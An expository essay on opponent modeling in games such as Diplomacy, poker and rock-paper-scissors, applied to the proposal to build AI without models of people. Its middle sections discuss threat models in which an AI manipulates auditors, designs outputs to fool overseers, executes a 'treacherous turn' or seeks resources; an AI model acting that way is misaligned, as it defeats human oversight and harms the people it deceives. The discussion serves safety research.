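# Generic Opponent Modeling and Human-Specific Models in Restricted AI

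## The question and the terms it needs

In game theory and artificial intelligence, opponent modeling means working out what another player knows, wants or is about to do. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) describes such a model as a function that takes in some of the history of an interaction and returns a prediction about the other player, such as their next move, style of play or current goal. The definition doesn't require the other player to be human, and some of the strongest game-playing programs have practiced only against copies of themselves. This matters outside games because some AI safety researchers propose keeping powerful systems ignorant of people. A restricted system is an AI whose developers deliberately confine its training to a limited domain, in this case one without data about people. It would lack a human model, meaning any component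 that carries information specific to how people think, choose or behave. It could still do generic opponent modeling, which infers another agent's hidden information, aims or weaknesses by methods that assume nothing specific to humans.

Generic opponent modeling has had mixed results in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players, each commanding a European power, write orders for their units in secret, reveal them together and fight over 34 supply centers. In the "no-press" form, they may not talk. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program that learned without data from human games. In a two-player variant, France against Austria, DORA averaged 78 percent of the points over 26 games against top human players, after a statistical correction for luck. A separately trained DORA for the seven-player game later entered a tournament against people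 who ranged from beginners to experts. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that it finished 32nd of the 43 ranked participants. Its average score of 13 percent was within the margin of error of an equal share, 14.3 percent, so it was a middling player. The two versions of the game use the same map and movement rules, and the main difference is that the full game has five more players.

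So what can a system that has never seen people do to people? It depends a good deal on the verb.

### Beating, coordinating, predicting, exploiting

Beating people means winning more than they do, however it is done. Coordinating with them means reaching a result that both sides want and that depends on their choices fitting together. Predicting a person means naming their next move before they make it. Exploiting people means adapting one's play to a weakness of one person, or of people in general, to win more than sound play alone would bring. Some of these can easily occur without the others, though a single lopsided match can look like proof of all four.

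Chess engines beat people without predicting their moves especially well. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) measured how often programs chose the same move as the human player in positions from online games between people. Stockfish, then the computer chess champion, matched 33 to 41 percent of moves, depending on how deep it searched. Leela, an engine that learned by playing itself, matched at most 46 percent. Maia, a network of similar design that learned from human games, passed 52 percent. Letting Maia search ahead lowered its accuracy, although search is a large part of what makes engines strong. The gap between Leela and Maia is modest. In many positions only one move is good, and people and engines both tend to find it.

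A program can also be excellent at a cooperative task but a poor partner in it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points together for each soup they deliver. Programs that had practiced with themselves scored very well with themselves but much worse with a program that imitated human players. Their scores also dropped with real people, though by less. In a later Overcooked study with 25 people, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), a plain self-trained program scored 2.08 on average. A program trained on various ways of working together scored 3.68, above an expert human partner's 3.25.

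Carroll and colleagues use two small decision trees to show that a person's mistake helps a program competing against them but hurts one cooperating with them. In the competitive tree, the program plans for the person's best reply and expects 3 points, but it may get 7 if the person errs. In the cooperative tree, the program aims for a joint 8 points, but the person takes the wrong branch and both get 1.

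Exploiting needs the least general skill of the four, at least in simple games. In *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) beat more than 95 percent of 52 students with a program that did little more than count. Conversely, a player who picks rock, paper and scissors at random with equal chances exploits no one, even though no one can beat that player on average.

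### The vocabulary, by way of rock-paper-scissors

A policy is a rule that tells a player what to do in each situation, possibly with some randomness. In rock-paper-scissors, "always play rock" is a policy, and so is "play each option a third of the time". In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. Self-play is reinforcement learning, or a related kind of training, in which the program's opponents or partners are copies of itself, including past versions (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*).

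Rock-paper-scissors is a two-player zero-sum game. If a win counts +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, one player's gain is the other's loss. It is also a game of imperfect information, because the players choose at the same time and neither sees the other's choice. Poker has imperfect information because some cards are hidden, while chess and Go have perfect information.

If a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, then paper earns r − s per round on average against that player, because it beats rock and loses to scissors. Similarly, scissors earns p − r and rock earns s − p. The best response is the move that earns the most, and the player's exploitability is how much that move earns beyond the value of the game, which here is zero. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz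 and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple program that plays 20 percent rock, 20 percent paper and 60 percent scissors. The best response to it is rock, which earns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 per round, or about 400 points in a match of 1,000 rounds.

The three quantities r − s, p − r and s − p add up to zero. The largest of them can therefore be zero only if all three are, which means r = p = s = 1/3. If both players randomize this way, neither can gain by changing only their own policy. A set of policies with that property is a (Nash) equilibrium.

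Self-play does not reach equilibrium automatically. A learner that starts with rock and keeps switching to the best response to its latest copy cycles endlessly through paper, scissors and rock. In an older method, fictitious play, each player responds to the frequencies of the other's entire past moves, and over time those frequencies settle at a third each. Sound self-play methods reach an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game, given enough computation, and in a balanced game a player at equilibrium will not lose on average whatever the opponent does. This includes human opponents, so such a program can do without human data. Real programs only approximate an equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues trained an opponent specifically against the two-player DORA, which had just beaten top human players, and the opponent won 90.5 percent of the time. The human players had also been free to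 practice against DORA before their counted games, but the trained opponent started from DORA's own networks and could play far more games against it than any person could.

A player that avoids losing does not necessarily win much. Lanctot and colleagues collected 43 hand-written rock-paper-scissors programs, most of them entries in two tournaments around 2000 and some of them deliberately weak. Choosing each move at random with equal probability gained nothing against these programs. The best adaptive program, Greenberg, won 288 points per 1,000 rounds on average by detecting patterns in its opponents' play and switching tactics to exploit them. The researchers also tested standard learning programs that had trained only against another learner of the same type, with a memory of up to ten rounds. None of these scored more than 18 points against the collection. The one that best balanced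 scoring and safety played close to randomly, which made it hard to exploit but almost unable to exploit others. The opponents were programs, so the figures do not carry over directly to people, but training only against its own type gives a learner little incentive to exploit other players' mistakes.

A small change to the payoffs turns the game into a mixed-motive game, in which players have reason both to compete and to cooperate. Suppose a win is worth 3 points, a draw 1 and a loss 0. The two players' points now add up to 3 in a decisive round but only 2 in a draw, so both would like to avoid draws, though each still prefers to win. Random play earns each player an average of 4/3 points per round. They can do better by taking turns: Ann plays paper, rock, paper, rock while Bob plays rock, paper, rock, paper, so each wins every other round and averages 1.5. Letting Bob win first would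 work equally well. Each schedule is a convention, one of several ways to coordinate that works only if the other players use it too. If Ann follows the schedule in which she wins first and Bob follows the one in which he does, they draw every round and get 1 point each, less than they would average by playing at random.

Something like this probably happened to the seven-player DORA. Diplomacy is zero-sum across all seven players, but two of them can gain together at a third's expense, and their attack succeeds only if one player's support order exactly matches the other's move. When Bakhtin and colleagues ran the same training twice from different random starting points, a single copy from one run scored only 3 to 8 percent against six copies from the other. DORA therefore had trouble with unfamiliar AI players as well as with humans.

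Behavioral cloning trains a network to copy recorded human choices. The network receives the situation a person faced and learns to give high probability to what the person did. In rock-paper-scissors, the situation would be the last few rounds, and the output would be a probability for each of the three moves. The result is a simple human model. Researchers also use such copies as a human proxy, a program or recording that stands in for people in a test. Carroll and colleagues divided their recordings of human players in two. They cloned one half to make a training partner and the other half to make a test partner, so that a program could not score well just because it had practiced with the test partner.

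### Where knowledge of an opponent comes from

One can derive the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors from its payoffs alone, and with it a policy that no opponent, human or otherwise, can beat on average. Classical chess programs similarly work from the rules, and Albrecht and Stone write that they optimize against a "worst-case, foolproof opponent". Such a program has no model of its actual opponent, so it forgoes what it could gain by exploiting that opponent's errors.

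A program can build a model of its opponent by observing play. Wang and colleagues' program kept several simple models, each of which recorded what the student tended to choose after the last one, two, three or more rounds. It then followed whichever model had done best recently. The version with five models averaged about 37 more wins than losses after 300 rounds. The counts started empty for every student, so the program had no prior data about people. But its designers had such data, and they chose the models with human patterns in mind after finding that different memory lengths worked against different players. It is hard to measure how much of a human model enters through such design choices, and the same problem applies to many systems that learn "from scratch".

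The proposal for restricted systems would take away prior data about the kind of opponent a program faces. Such data lets a program target a weakness from the first move. *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* (2016) found that people tend to overplay rock, so it would make sense to start by playing paper slightly more often. The advantage looks small, however. According to *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* (2025), the bias is slight and does not appear in every study. In Wang and colleagues' data, the students chose rock about 107 times in 300 rounds, paper 96 times and scissors 97 times. Playing paper every round would have earned roughly 10 points against those frequencies, and only if nobody noticed. The adaptive program earned 37 points, mostly by exploiting the order in which particular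 students made their choices. In this game, then, observing the individual opponent was worth more than knowing how people play on average, and a ban on human training data would not stop a system from observing its opponent. A richer game, or an encounter too short for observation, could reverse the comparison.

Each kind of evidence bears on a different part of the question. A theorem holds for every opponent, but only in the class of games it covers. Matches against experts show whether a program can beat them, but reveal little about how it won. Tests with unfamiliar partners measure coordination, though when the partner is a human proxy, the result depends on how closely the proxy plays like a person. Laboratory studies of human play identify weaknesses that could be exploited, but don't show that a program would find them. Studies that predict human play from recorded games measure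 how much human data adds, but a program gains from a correct prediction only when it acts on it. The most direct evidence on exploitation comes from experiments in which programs adapted to people, and those mostly use games about as simple as rock-paper-scissors.

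## The case for building AI without models of people

Most plans for making advanced AI safe have it learn about the people it is supposed to serve, for example by inferring what they want from their choices, ratings or corrections. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of the AI company DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave reasons to be wary of this. They wanted researchers to work more on designs that don't model people, alongside the usual kind, but they did not regard their arguments as decisive.

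### Audits and manipulation

Suppose an AI designs the mass transit system for a new city. Its developers don't fully trust it, so they first run it in isolation on data from a made-up city, and then on data from some much stranger made-up cities. Each time the designs look reasonable and come with sensible metrics and arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the developers should go ahead with the real city depends a good deal on whether the system has a human model. A system without one doesn't know what impresses its judges, so a design that looks good probably is good. If the system does have one, the developers have to worry that it made the design to please the judges rather than to serve the passengers.

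An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and auditors approve 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. Out of 100 designs, they approve 45 good ones and 5 bad ones, so 90 percent of the approved designs are good. Now suppose another system produces just as many good designs but can make bad ones look right, so that auditors approve 80 percent of the bad ones. They then approve 45 good designs and 40 bad ones, so only about 53 percent of the approved designs are good, compared with 50 percent of all the designs.

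Kumar and Garrabrant make the argument using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. A human model raises the mutual information between the system's output and the human judgment meant to check it, so the check is less independent. They compare this to a student who prepares by studying past tests instead of the material. They concede that leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem, because developers who reject a flawed design and debug the system until its designs pass are also unintentionally selecting for designs that fool them. But this pressure acts only between versions of the system, so they expect it to be weaker than pressure that acts inside the system whenever it searches for a design.

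Kumar and Garrabrant's other main argument is that a faulty system can do more harm if its knowledge is about people. Their toy example is a sign error that makes a system pursue the opposite of its intended objective. A system meant to satisfy human preferences would then pursue what people least want, whereas one meant to solve puzzles would just leave them unsolved. A good psychological model would also help a misbehaving system predict which mistakes its overseers will make and which loopholes they will miss. Kumar and Garrabrant call human modeling "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a system that models people accurately needs little change to use its model against them.

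They list some further risks. If a system accurately holds its owners' values, outsiders could use threats to extract something from it. A detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer. They also say that predicting people might produce parts of the system that pursue their own goals, but think human models add little to this risk. Evidence from games is mostly relevant to manipulation, since manipulating someone largely means exploiting them.

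### What a task gives away

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that a system without a human model may be hard to put to good use. Even if it has mastered theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing, someone still has to use that ability to make the future better, which requires translating human aims into tasks that make no reference to people. Such explicit specifications tend to leave out things people care about. For some jobs, imitating human thinking may also work best, and it could be hard to copy the thinking without also copying a lot of information about human preferences.

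The most important difficulty here is implicit human models. Even a task that seems to have nothing to do with people leaks a little information about why people set it. The transit problem leaks a lot, because a usable specification has to cover details such as how far passengers will walk to a stop and when they travel to work. Abstract puzzles leak less, but they still contain some information about their designers. So do the games in which programs learn by self-play. People invented poker and Diplomacy for other people to play, so the rules alone reveal something about what people can keep track of and find worth competing over. A restricted system therefore still has some information about people, though very little.

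How little an AI learns about people depends largely on its training material. Kumar and Garrabrant thought an AI would be much less likely to develop human models in a virtual world generated by a program than from human text and video. The leading systems of 2026 learn from vast amounts of human text, so they do not meet the restriction. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that such systems changed people's political opinions more than elite debaters did and increased donations to a charity by over three times as much as professional canvassers. When held to human message lengths and writing speeds, however, the AI only tied with coached debaters.

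The 2020 "STEM AI" proposal is a more specific plan for a restricted system. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to check that it was not reasoning about anything else. Such a system could be very valuable if it designed drugs or new materials. It could do little to make other AI systems safe, however, because that work requires thinking about people, which STEM AI must avoid to be safe itself. Developers would also have to check any models that the system built, since these might reason about the outside world even if the original never did.

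### Garrabrant and Shah on closeness

In February 2021 Garrabrant discussed human models with Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who had criticized the 2019 post. Bensinger (2021), in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*, published an edited transcript. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do.)

By then Garrabrant's main reason had changed. He still thought a system could slip from modeling people into manipulating them, but he now worried more that overseers who looked inside the system would be unable to tell the two apart. With 20 years of work, he thought, researchers might learn to distinguish superhuman reasoning about physics from reasoning about people. But he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models its overseers to help them from one that models them to manipulate them. He therefore wanted to draw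 the line between physics and all modeling of people, where overseers might be able to see it. Such a rule would exclude plenty of harmless reasoning about people, but someone could perhaps enforce it.

Nobody yet knows how to enforce the restriction. Garrabrant imagined something like a test for mutual information between the system and human beings. Donald Hobson, who was in the audience, objected that this would flag any system that knows physics, because people are physical objects and such a system shares some information with them. He said a useful test would have to subtract that background. Garrabrant agreed that mutual information was not the right measure and said that the right concept might not have been invented yet.

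Shah preferred to rate human modeling on a scale from 0 to 10. He thought a system's place on the scale depends mainly on its task, and much less on whether people provide the training feedback. An AI for physics needs to know little about people, while an AI for sales or marketing needs to know a lot. He and Garrabrant tested this view on iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a method in which people with AI assistants break hard problems into easier ones and a new system learns from what they do. Garrabrant pointed out that under IDA people judge how the system reasons as well as whether its answers are right. Shah came to agree that this puts much more information about people into the system, which he said he had not appreciated before. He suggested it might multiply the human information in a physics AI by ten, a number he admitted making up, and might add 1 percent for a sales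 AI.

Judging how a system reasons is a way to keep its reasoning under control, but it also teaches the system about the people doing the judging, which makes Garrabrant's line much harder to maintain. If people score only the results, the system has to discover how to reason through something like evolution, and it may settle on methods that nobody understands. Garrabrant called these risks different in kind and was not sure which was worse. He was not satisfied with any existing plan, so he wanted researchers to work on both.

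Shah was more hopeful about human oversight, which he expected to be good enough to prevent manipulation even by a system that had learned a fair amount about people. He rated the IDA route as more than a hundred times as likely to work when the goal is a complete plan and not only low risk. He would not have put resources into avoiding human models, but he did favor steering AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, which reduces human modeling through the choice of task. Much of the disagreement is about how well people can oversee a machine's reasoning, which can't be settled by results from games.

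Some game-playing programs are working examples of the systems in dispute. Shah remarked that one of the safety methods under discussion, if stripped of all feedback on reasoning, would amount to something like AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that mastered chess and Go through self-play. Garrabrant gave a Go program as an example of an AI that does not model humans, and thought similar methods might work for some physics and mathematics. A program that has learned only from wins and losses against itself is about as far from human feedback as current methods allow, so it is a reasonable example to study when asking what a restricted system could do to people.

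### Four premises

Neither Kumar and Garrabrant's post nor Bensinger's transcript tests whether skill learned against artificial agents would itself carry over to people. In the transcript Shah spells out why one might expect a restricted system to be safe. It could not successfully carry out a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to act against its overseers, because doing so requires a model of those overseers. He mostly accepted this for systems somewhat more capable than people, but not for much stronger ones. For the argument to go through, four things need to be true. The list is a reconstruction, and neither text sets it out:

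1. Generic skill alone is not enough to beat people in ways that matter.
2. Generic skill alone does not predict what people will do.
3. The human data that would close the gap is large enough for developers to withhold.
4. The system cannot get the same knowledge by interacting with people.

If generic skill is enough to beat people, then keeping the system ignorant of them offers little protection. Similarly, an audience member worried that an AI that understood agents in general might attack whoever was running its isolated test environment, without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant replied that thinking about agents in general is "already scary, but not as scary". Shah thought that anyone building AI without models of people should probably forbid reasoning about agents altogether. That rule would exclude a good poker program, which has to reason about what its opponent may be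 holding. Garrabrant also worried that a system that couldn't reason about agents couldn't do anything very powerful.

Whether this premise is true depends on what "in ways that matter" covers. If it covers every contest, the premise is false, because DORA beat top players at two-player Diplomacy without any human data. The premise has to be about contests that resemble deceiving an overseer or gaining influence over a group, and it is not obvious which games those are.

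Prediction needs a separate premise because generic skill does predict people to some extent. Leela, for example, predicts some human chess moves. The safety case holds only if manipulation depends on the behavior that generic skill fails to predict, such as the mistakes that people make and machines don't. The argument about audits also depends on the premise about prediction, but hardly at all on the premise about beating people, because a program could be unbeatable at poker and still be unable to predict which transit designs its auditors like.

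Withholding data about people works only if an AI would need a lot of it to get from generic opponent modeling to a useful model of humans. Developers can leave books out of the training data, but they can't remove every trace of human purpose from the tasks they assign or every assumption about people from their design choices. If a few thousand recorded human decisions were enough to build a useful model, a carelessly assembled data set or a revealing task might supply them. The amount of data needed can be measured, at least in games.

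Even if no information about people leaks in during training, the system may learn about them once it is in use. Shah suggested that a very capable STEM AI with goals of its own might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world. It could then learn about people quickly and turn against them. Garrabrant answered that he wanted to rely on restricted systems only until they had helped bring about something safer. The premise would then have to hold only for less capable systems, but learning by interaction does not always take much capability, as the simple rock-paper-scissors program of Wang and colleagues showed. The test that Garrabrant hoped for could let overseers see when a system began to model them and stop it, so the case would depend less on this premise. Until such a test exists, developers would also have to limit what the system can observe of the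 people who use it.

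## Theory: when strong play needs a model of the opponent

DORA's wins over top players in two-player Diplomacy are less surprising in light of a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928. It covers two-player zero-sum games with a finite number of moves. Let u(x, y) be the first player's average winnings when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses strategy y. Every such game has a value v for which

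max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v.

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee winning, even if the second player knows x and picks the most damaging reply. The middle is the least the second player can limit the first player to winning, if the first player can reply to y. In rock-paper-scissors without randomness, these would be −1 and +1, since whoever reveals a move loses. When the players can randomize, both are 0.

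### Why an equilibrium strategy is safe

Suppose x* and y* form an equilibrium in which the first player wins v on average. The second player has no better reply to x* than y*. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, x* earns at least v on average against every opponent, including one who has read the strategy in advance. This holds however the opponent thinks, so the program doesn't need to detect whether it is facing a person. In a balanced game, or one in which the players take turns going first, v is zero, though luck can still decide a short match.

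Equilibrium strategies in these games are also interchangeable. If two laboratories solve the same game separately and find different equilibria, one laboratory's x* still earns exactly v against the other's y*, because x* guarantees at least v and y* limits the opponent to at most v. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, give this as the reason a program can prepare for a human Go champion by playing itself, whichever equilibrium it finds.

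### Finding the equilibrium by regret

The theorem guarantees that a safe strategy exists but does not provide one. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) introduced a method called regret matching, which many game-playing programs have used in some form. A player's regret for a move is how much more that move would have won than the one played. The player adds up these regrets over past rounds and chooses each move with a probability proportional to its total, ignoring moves with a negative total.

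*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) works through two rounds of rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar. In the first round, the player loses with rock against paper. Paper would have drawn (1 dollar better), and scissors would have won (2 dollars better). In the second, the player loses with scissors against rock.

| Round | Move and reply | Regret for rock, paper, scissors | Running total | Probabilities for the next round |
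|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock, paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | scissors, rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |

An opponent who knew the method could calculate that paper was now the most likely move and play scissors, winning a third of a dollar on average. Regret matching is therefore risky to use directly in play. Instead, a program uses it for both sides of a long practice match and keeps each side's average probabilities over all the rounds. The probabilities fluctuate from round to round, but in a two-player zero-sum game the averages approach an equilibrium.

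Suppose that after many rounds the first player has won an average of m per round, and neither side's regret for any single move exceeds a small amount e per round. Then no strategy would have won the first player more than m + e against the second player's average play, so v is at most m + e. No strategy of the second player would have held the first player's average play below m − e, so the first player's average strategy earns at least m − e, and therefore at least v − 2e, against anyone. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, the version they used for DORA needs at most on the order of 1/e² rounds, so halving e can take about four times as many rounds.

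The program never models its opponent. Hart and Mas-Colell stress that a player following their procedure needs to know only its own payoffs and the history of play, and doesn't have to know the other players' payoffs or predict what they will do.

### Hidden cards

Poker adds hidden cards and several decisions in a row. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) extended regret matching to such games with counterfactual regret minimization, which keeps a separate table of regrets for each information set. An information set is everything a player knows when making a decision.

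Neller and Lanctot illustrate it with Kuhn poker, a toy game played with cards numbered 1 to 3. Two players each put in a chip and draw a card, and the first player may bet another chip or pass. A player who faces a bet can call it by adding a chip or fold and lose the pot. If nobody bets, or someone calls, the higher card wins. There are 12 information sets, such as "I hold a 2, I passed and my opponent bet". For each one, the program calculates how much better each available choice would have done, called its regret, and weights it by the chance that the deal and the opponent's choices lead there. The weight ignores the probability of the player's own earlier choices, as if the player had been aiming for that situation. Zinkevich and colleagues showed that reducing these separate regrets also reduces regret over the whole game, so two copies playing each other approach an equilibrium. They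 used the method to solve simplified versions of Texas hold'em with as many as a trillion states, about 100 times more than earlier methods could handle.

Bluffing in the equilibrium of Kuhn poker follows from arithmetic, although it may look like a psychological skill. After the first player passes, the second player always bets with a 3, always passes with a 2, and bets one time in three with a 1, which would lose if the cards were shown. A first player who holds a 2 and faces a bet can therefore infer that the second player has a 3 three times in four. Calling wins 2 chips a quarter of the time and loses 2 the rest of the time, for an average loss of 1, the same as folding. If the second player bluffed less often, the first player would do better to fold every 2, and if the second player bluffed more often, to call every time. This is a very pure form of generic opponent modeling, because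 the program draws a correct conclusion about a hidden card from the behavior of a sound opponent, without any information about how people bet.

### What ignorance costs

Neller and Lanctot also describe a rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock 40 percent of the time and paper and scissors 30 percent each. Playing paper every time beats the rock and loses to the scissors, for an average gain of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per round. Equilibrium play earns nothing, as it does against everyone in this game. So a player who doesn't know about the bias misses out on a tenth of a point per round. But acting on it carries a risk:

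| Strategy | Opponent plays 40/30/30 | Opponent switches to scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | +0.1 | −1 |

One round against an opponent who has caught on cancels the average gain from ten, and always playing paper loses on average if the opponent answers with scissors in more than one round in 11. Playing paper half the time and at random otherwise doesn't improve the ratio, since the player then gains 0.05 or loses 0.5. Research on safe exploitation studies how to limit such losses.

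A player can also discover the bias by observation, but the result of playing paper varies so much from round to round that the average profit takes about 276 rounds to reach twice its standard error.

Neller and Lanctot's sample program runs regret matching for a million rounds against this fixed opponent, and its average strategy approaches the best response, which is to always play paper. The same method finds the equilibrium if a second copy of it replaces the biased player. Only the choice of practice opponent determines whether the program learns to exploit here, so practice against a good imitation of people would be enough to teach it to exploit them.

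In most games, unlike rock-paper-scissors, equilibrium play can profit from an opponent's mistakes. In Kuhn poker, a second player who follows the equilibrium wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand against a sound first player. Suppose the first player always begins by passing, which is sound, but calls every bet when holding a 1, which can't win. That loses an extra chip in one deal out of six, so the second player now wins an average of 4/18 of a chip per hand without changing strategy. Poker programs trained by self-play can profit from people's mistakes in the same way, without any information about those people.

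The equilibrium strategy gains nothing extra from other mistakes. If the first player instead folds every 2 when facing a bet, it still wins only 1/18 per hand. To profit from the timid folding, the second player has to bluff with every 1, which raises the winnings to 3/18. This is exploitation in the sense used here, and it is vulnerable in the same way as playing only paper, because if the first player starts calling with every 2, the constant bluffer loses 3/18 per hand. How much a model of people adds to strong play therefore depends on which kind of mistake they make. A program profits from outright blunders without such a model, but it needs one to profit from predictable habits like timid folding.

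### Where the guarantee stops

The safety argument assumes that an opponent can hurt the program only by helping themselves. This no longer holds with a third player, even if the gains and losses still add up to zero. Suppose three players each pick heads or tails in secret, and any player who differs from the other two gives each of them 1 point. Everyone picking at random is an equilibrium, and each player then averages zero. But if two players agree to pick heads, the third, still picking at random, will differ from them half the time and lose an average of 1 point per round. Neither of the two could have gained by deviating alone. If the two instead both follow a coin toss that the third player can't see, the third player has no strategy that avoids the loss.

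An algorithm can play well without a theoretical guarantee. Bakhtin and colleagues note that regret matching has produced strong strategies for six-player poker, where players have little to gain from helping each other.

Shared interests cause a different problem, because equilibria are no longer interchangeable. Neller and Lanctot describe a couple, Monica and Gary, who want to go out together. Monica gets 2 points and Gary 1 if both go to a movie, the reverse if both go to a football game, and neither gets anything if they go separately. Going to the movie together and going to the game together are both equilibria, but if Monica follows the first and Gary the second, both get nothing. They could flip a coin to decide where they both go, which would give each an average of 1.5 points. This is a correlated equilibrium, in which each player does best by following a shared signal as long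 as the others do.

Hart and Mas-Colell proved that play under their procedure approaches the set of correlated equilibria for any number of players. They stressed that it cannot guarantee a Nash equilibrium, partly because all the players have seen the same past rounds, and this shared history can serve as a signal. Shared history also helps copies of a program coordinate in self-play, but a person who joins later does not share it.

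### Counting conventions

In the simplest matching game, two players each choose A or B, and both score 1 if their choices match and 0 if not. Suppose people always choose B. A self-play program that settled on A in training scores 1 with copies of itself and 0 with people. With people, a program that chooses at random scores 0.5 on average, and one with correct information about their convention scores 1. Before training, the self-play program was equally likely to settle on B, so its expected score with people was also 0.5. Developers can't tell from its perfect self-play score which convention it has learned.

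With k equally good conventions, random choice succeeds one time in k. Identifying the right convention takes log2(k) bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. With a thousand conventions, about ten bits raise the score from 0.001 to 1. This is a problem for efforts to protect people by withholding data about them, because a small amount of information about a convention can bring a very large benefit.

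Sometimes a program can do without the missing information. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes two strangers who each pick one of ten levers and get a point if they pick the same one. If the levers are indistinguishable, the best they can average is 0.1. If one lever is worth only 0.9 and the rest are still worth 1, both should choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out and they would otherwise be guessing among nine. Ordinary self-play never settles on that lever, because two copies training together can easily agree on one worth 1. Hu and colleagues therefore randomly shuffle the partner's labels for equivalent options during training, so that the program can't rely on an arbitrary choice.

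They also tested this method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give limited hints. Programs trained by ordinary self-play averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with themselves but 2.52 with separately trained programs of the same type. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with the best program trained on shuffled labels and 9.15 with a leading self-play program. Avoiding arbitrary conventions therefore improved play with people without any data about them, but the average was still more than nine points below the maximum. The method also makes no use of people's ability to coordinate through labels. Two friends who lose each other in New York may both think of the same meeting place, although the payoffs would be the same at any other street corner.

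Success in real domains often depends on many small conventions fitting together, and rarely on a simple list of k conventions. If it depends on ten independent yes-or-no conventions, a program that guesses each at random gets all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues found one program that used a hint about a certain color to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took it to mean "play your second". One such misunderstanding can make later hints useless too.

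Many conventions also depend on context. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the local human custom rather than a solution of its own. The car can't infer who goes first at the stop from which side of the road people drive on, so it would need to observe each convention separately. People also differ in which convention they follow. If 70 percent choose B and 30 percent choose A, a program that knows the majority convention scores 0.7 on average with strangers, and it has to observe the individual to do better.

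Language is the clearest case for Bakhtin and colleagues, who point out that a program trained by self-play alone would almost certainly not arrive at English, even with unlimited computing power. As a crude estimate, specifying one pairing of 20,000 words with 20,000 meanings takes about 257,000 bits. That is far too much to guess, though it is only about 32 kilobytes. The estimate leaves out grammar and everything that depends on context.

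### A few observations added to self-play

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested how much data a program needs to find a group's convention. Their program learns by self-play but also has a small set of observations, each recording a situation and what a member of the group did in it. Training penalizes the program for giving low probability to the recorded actions. Self-play teaches it to play well, so the observations only have to steer it toward one of the few equilibria that self-play could produce.

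In a traffic game, ten drivers cross a grid to reach their goals and lose points when they collide. Over 20 training runs, self-play produced two conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right, and a driver trained under one did badly among drivers trained under the other. Training took 800,000 episodes, but 20 observations, two per driver, were enough to lead a new program to the group's convention. Behavioral cloning from the same 20 observations did not produce a competent driver. In principle, one bit is enough to specify left or right. The program probably needed more than one observation because a driver on an empty stretch reveals little about which side the group prefers.

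In a language game, a speaker sees which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to go to that landmark. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to assign a different symbol to each landmark, so specifying one takes about 13 bits. Copying the observed behavior was enough for the speaker, because its only task is to match landmarks with symbols. The listener also has to navigate. Listeners that only copied did very badly with fewer than about a thousand observations, but a relatively small number of observations worked well when combined with self-play.

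The third game was a stag hunt on a small grid. A player could collect plants alone for 1 point apiece, or both players could step on a stag at the same moment and get 5 points each. Programs trained by self-play never learned to hunt, because hunting isn't worthwhile while the partner is still bad at it. Lerer and Peysakhovich had to change the payoffs temporarily to produce a partner that hunted. New programs given a moderate number of observations of that partner often learned to hunt under the original payoffs, and scored higher than self-play programs did when paired with each other.

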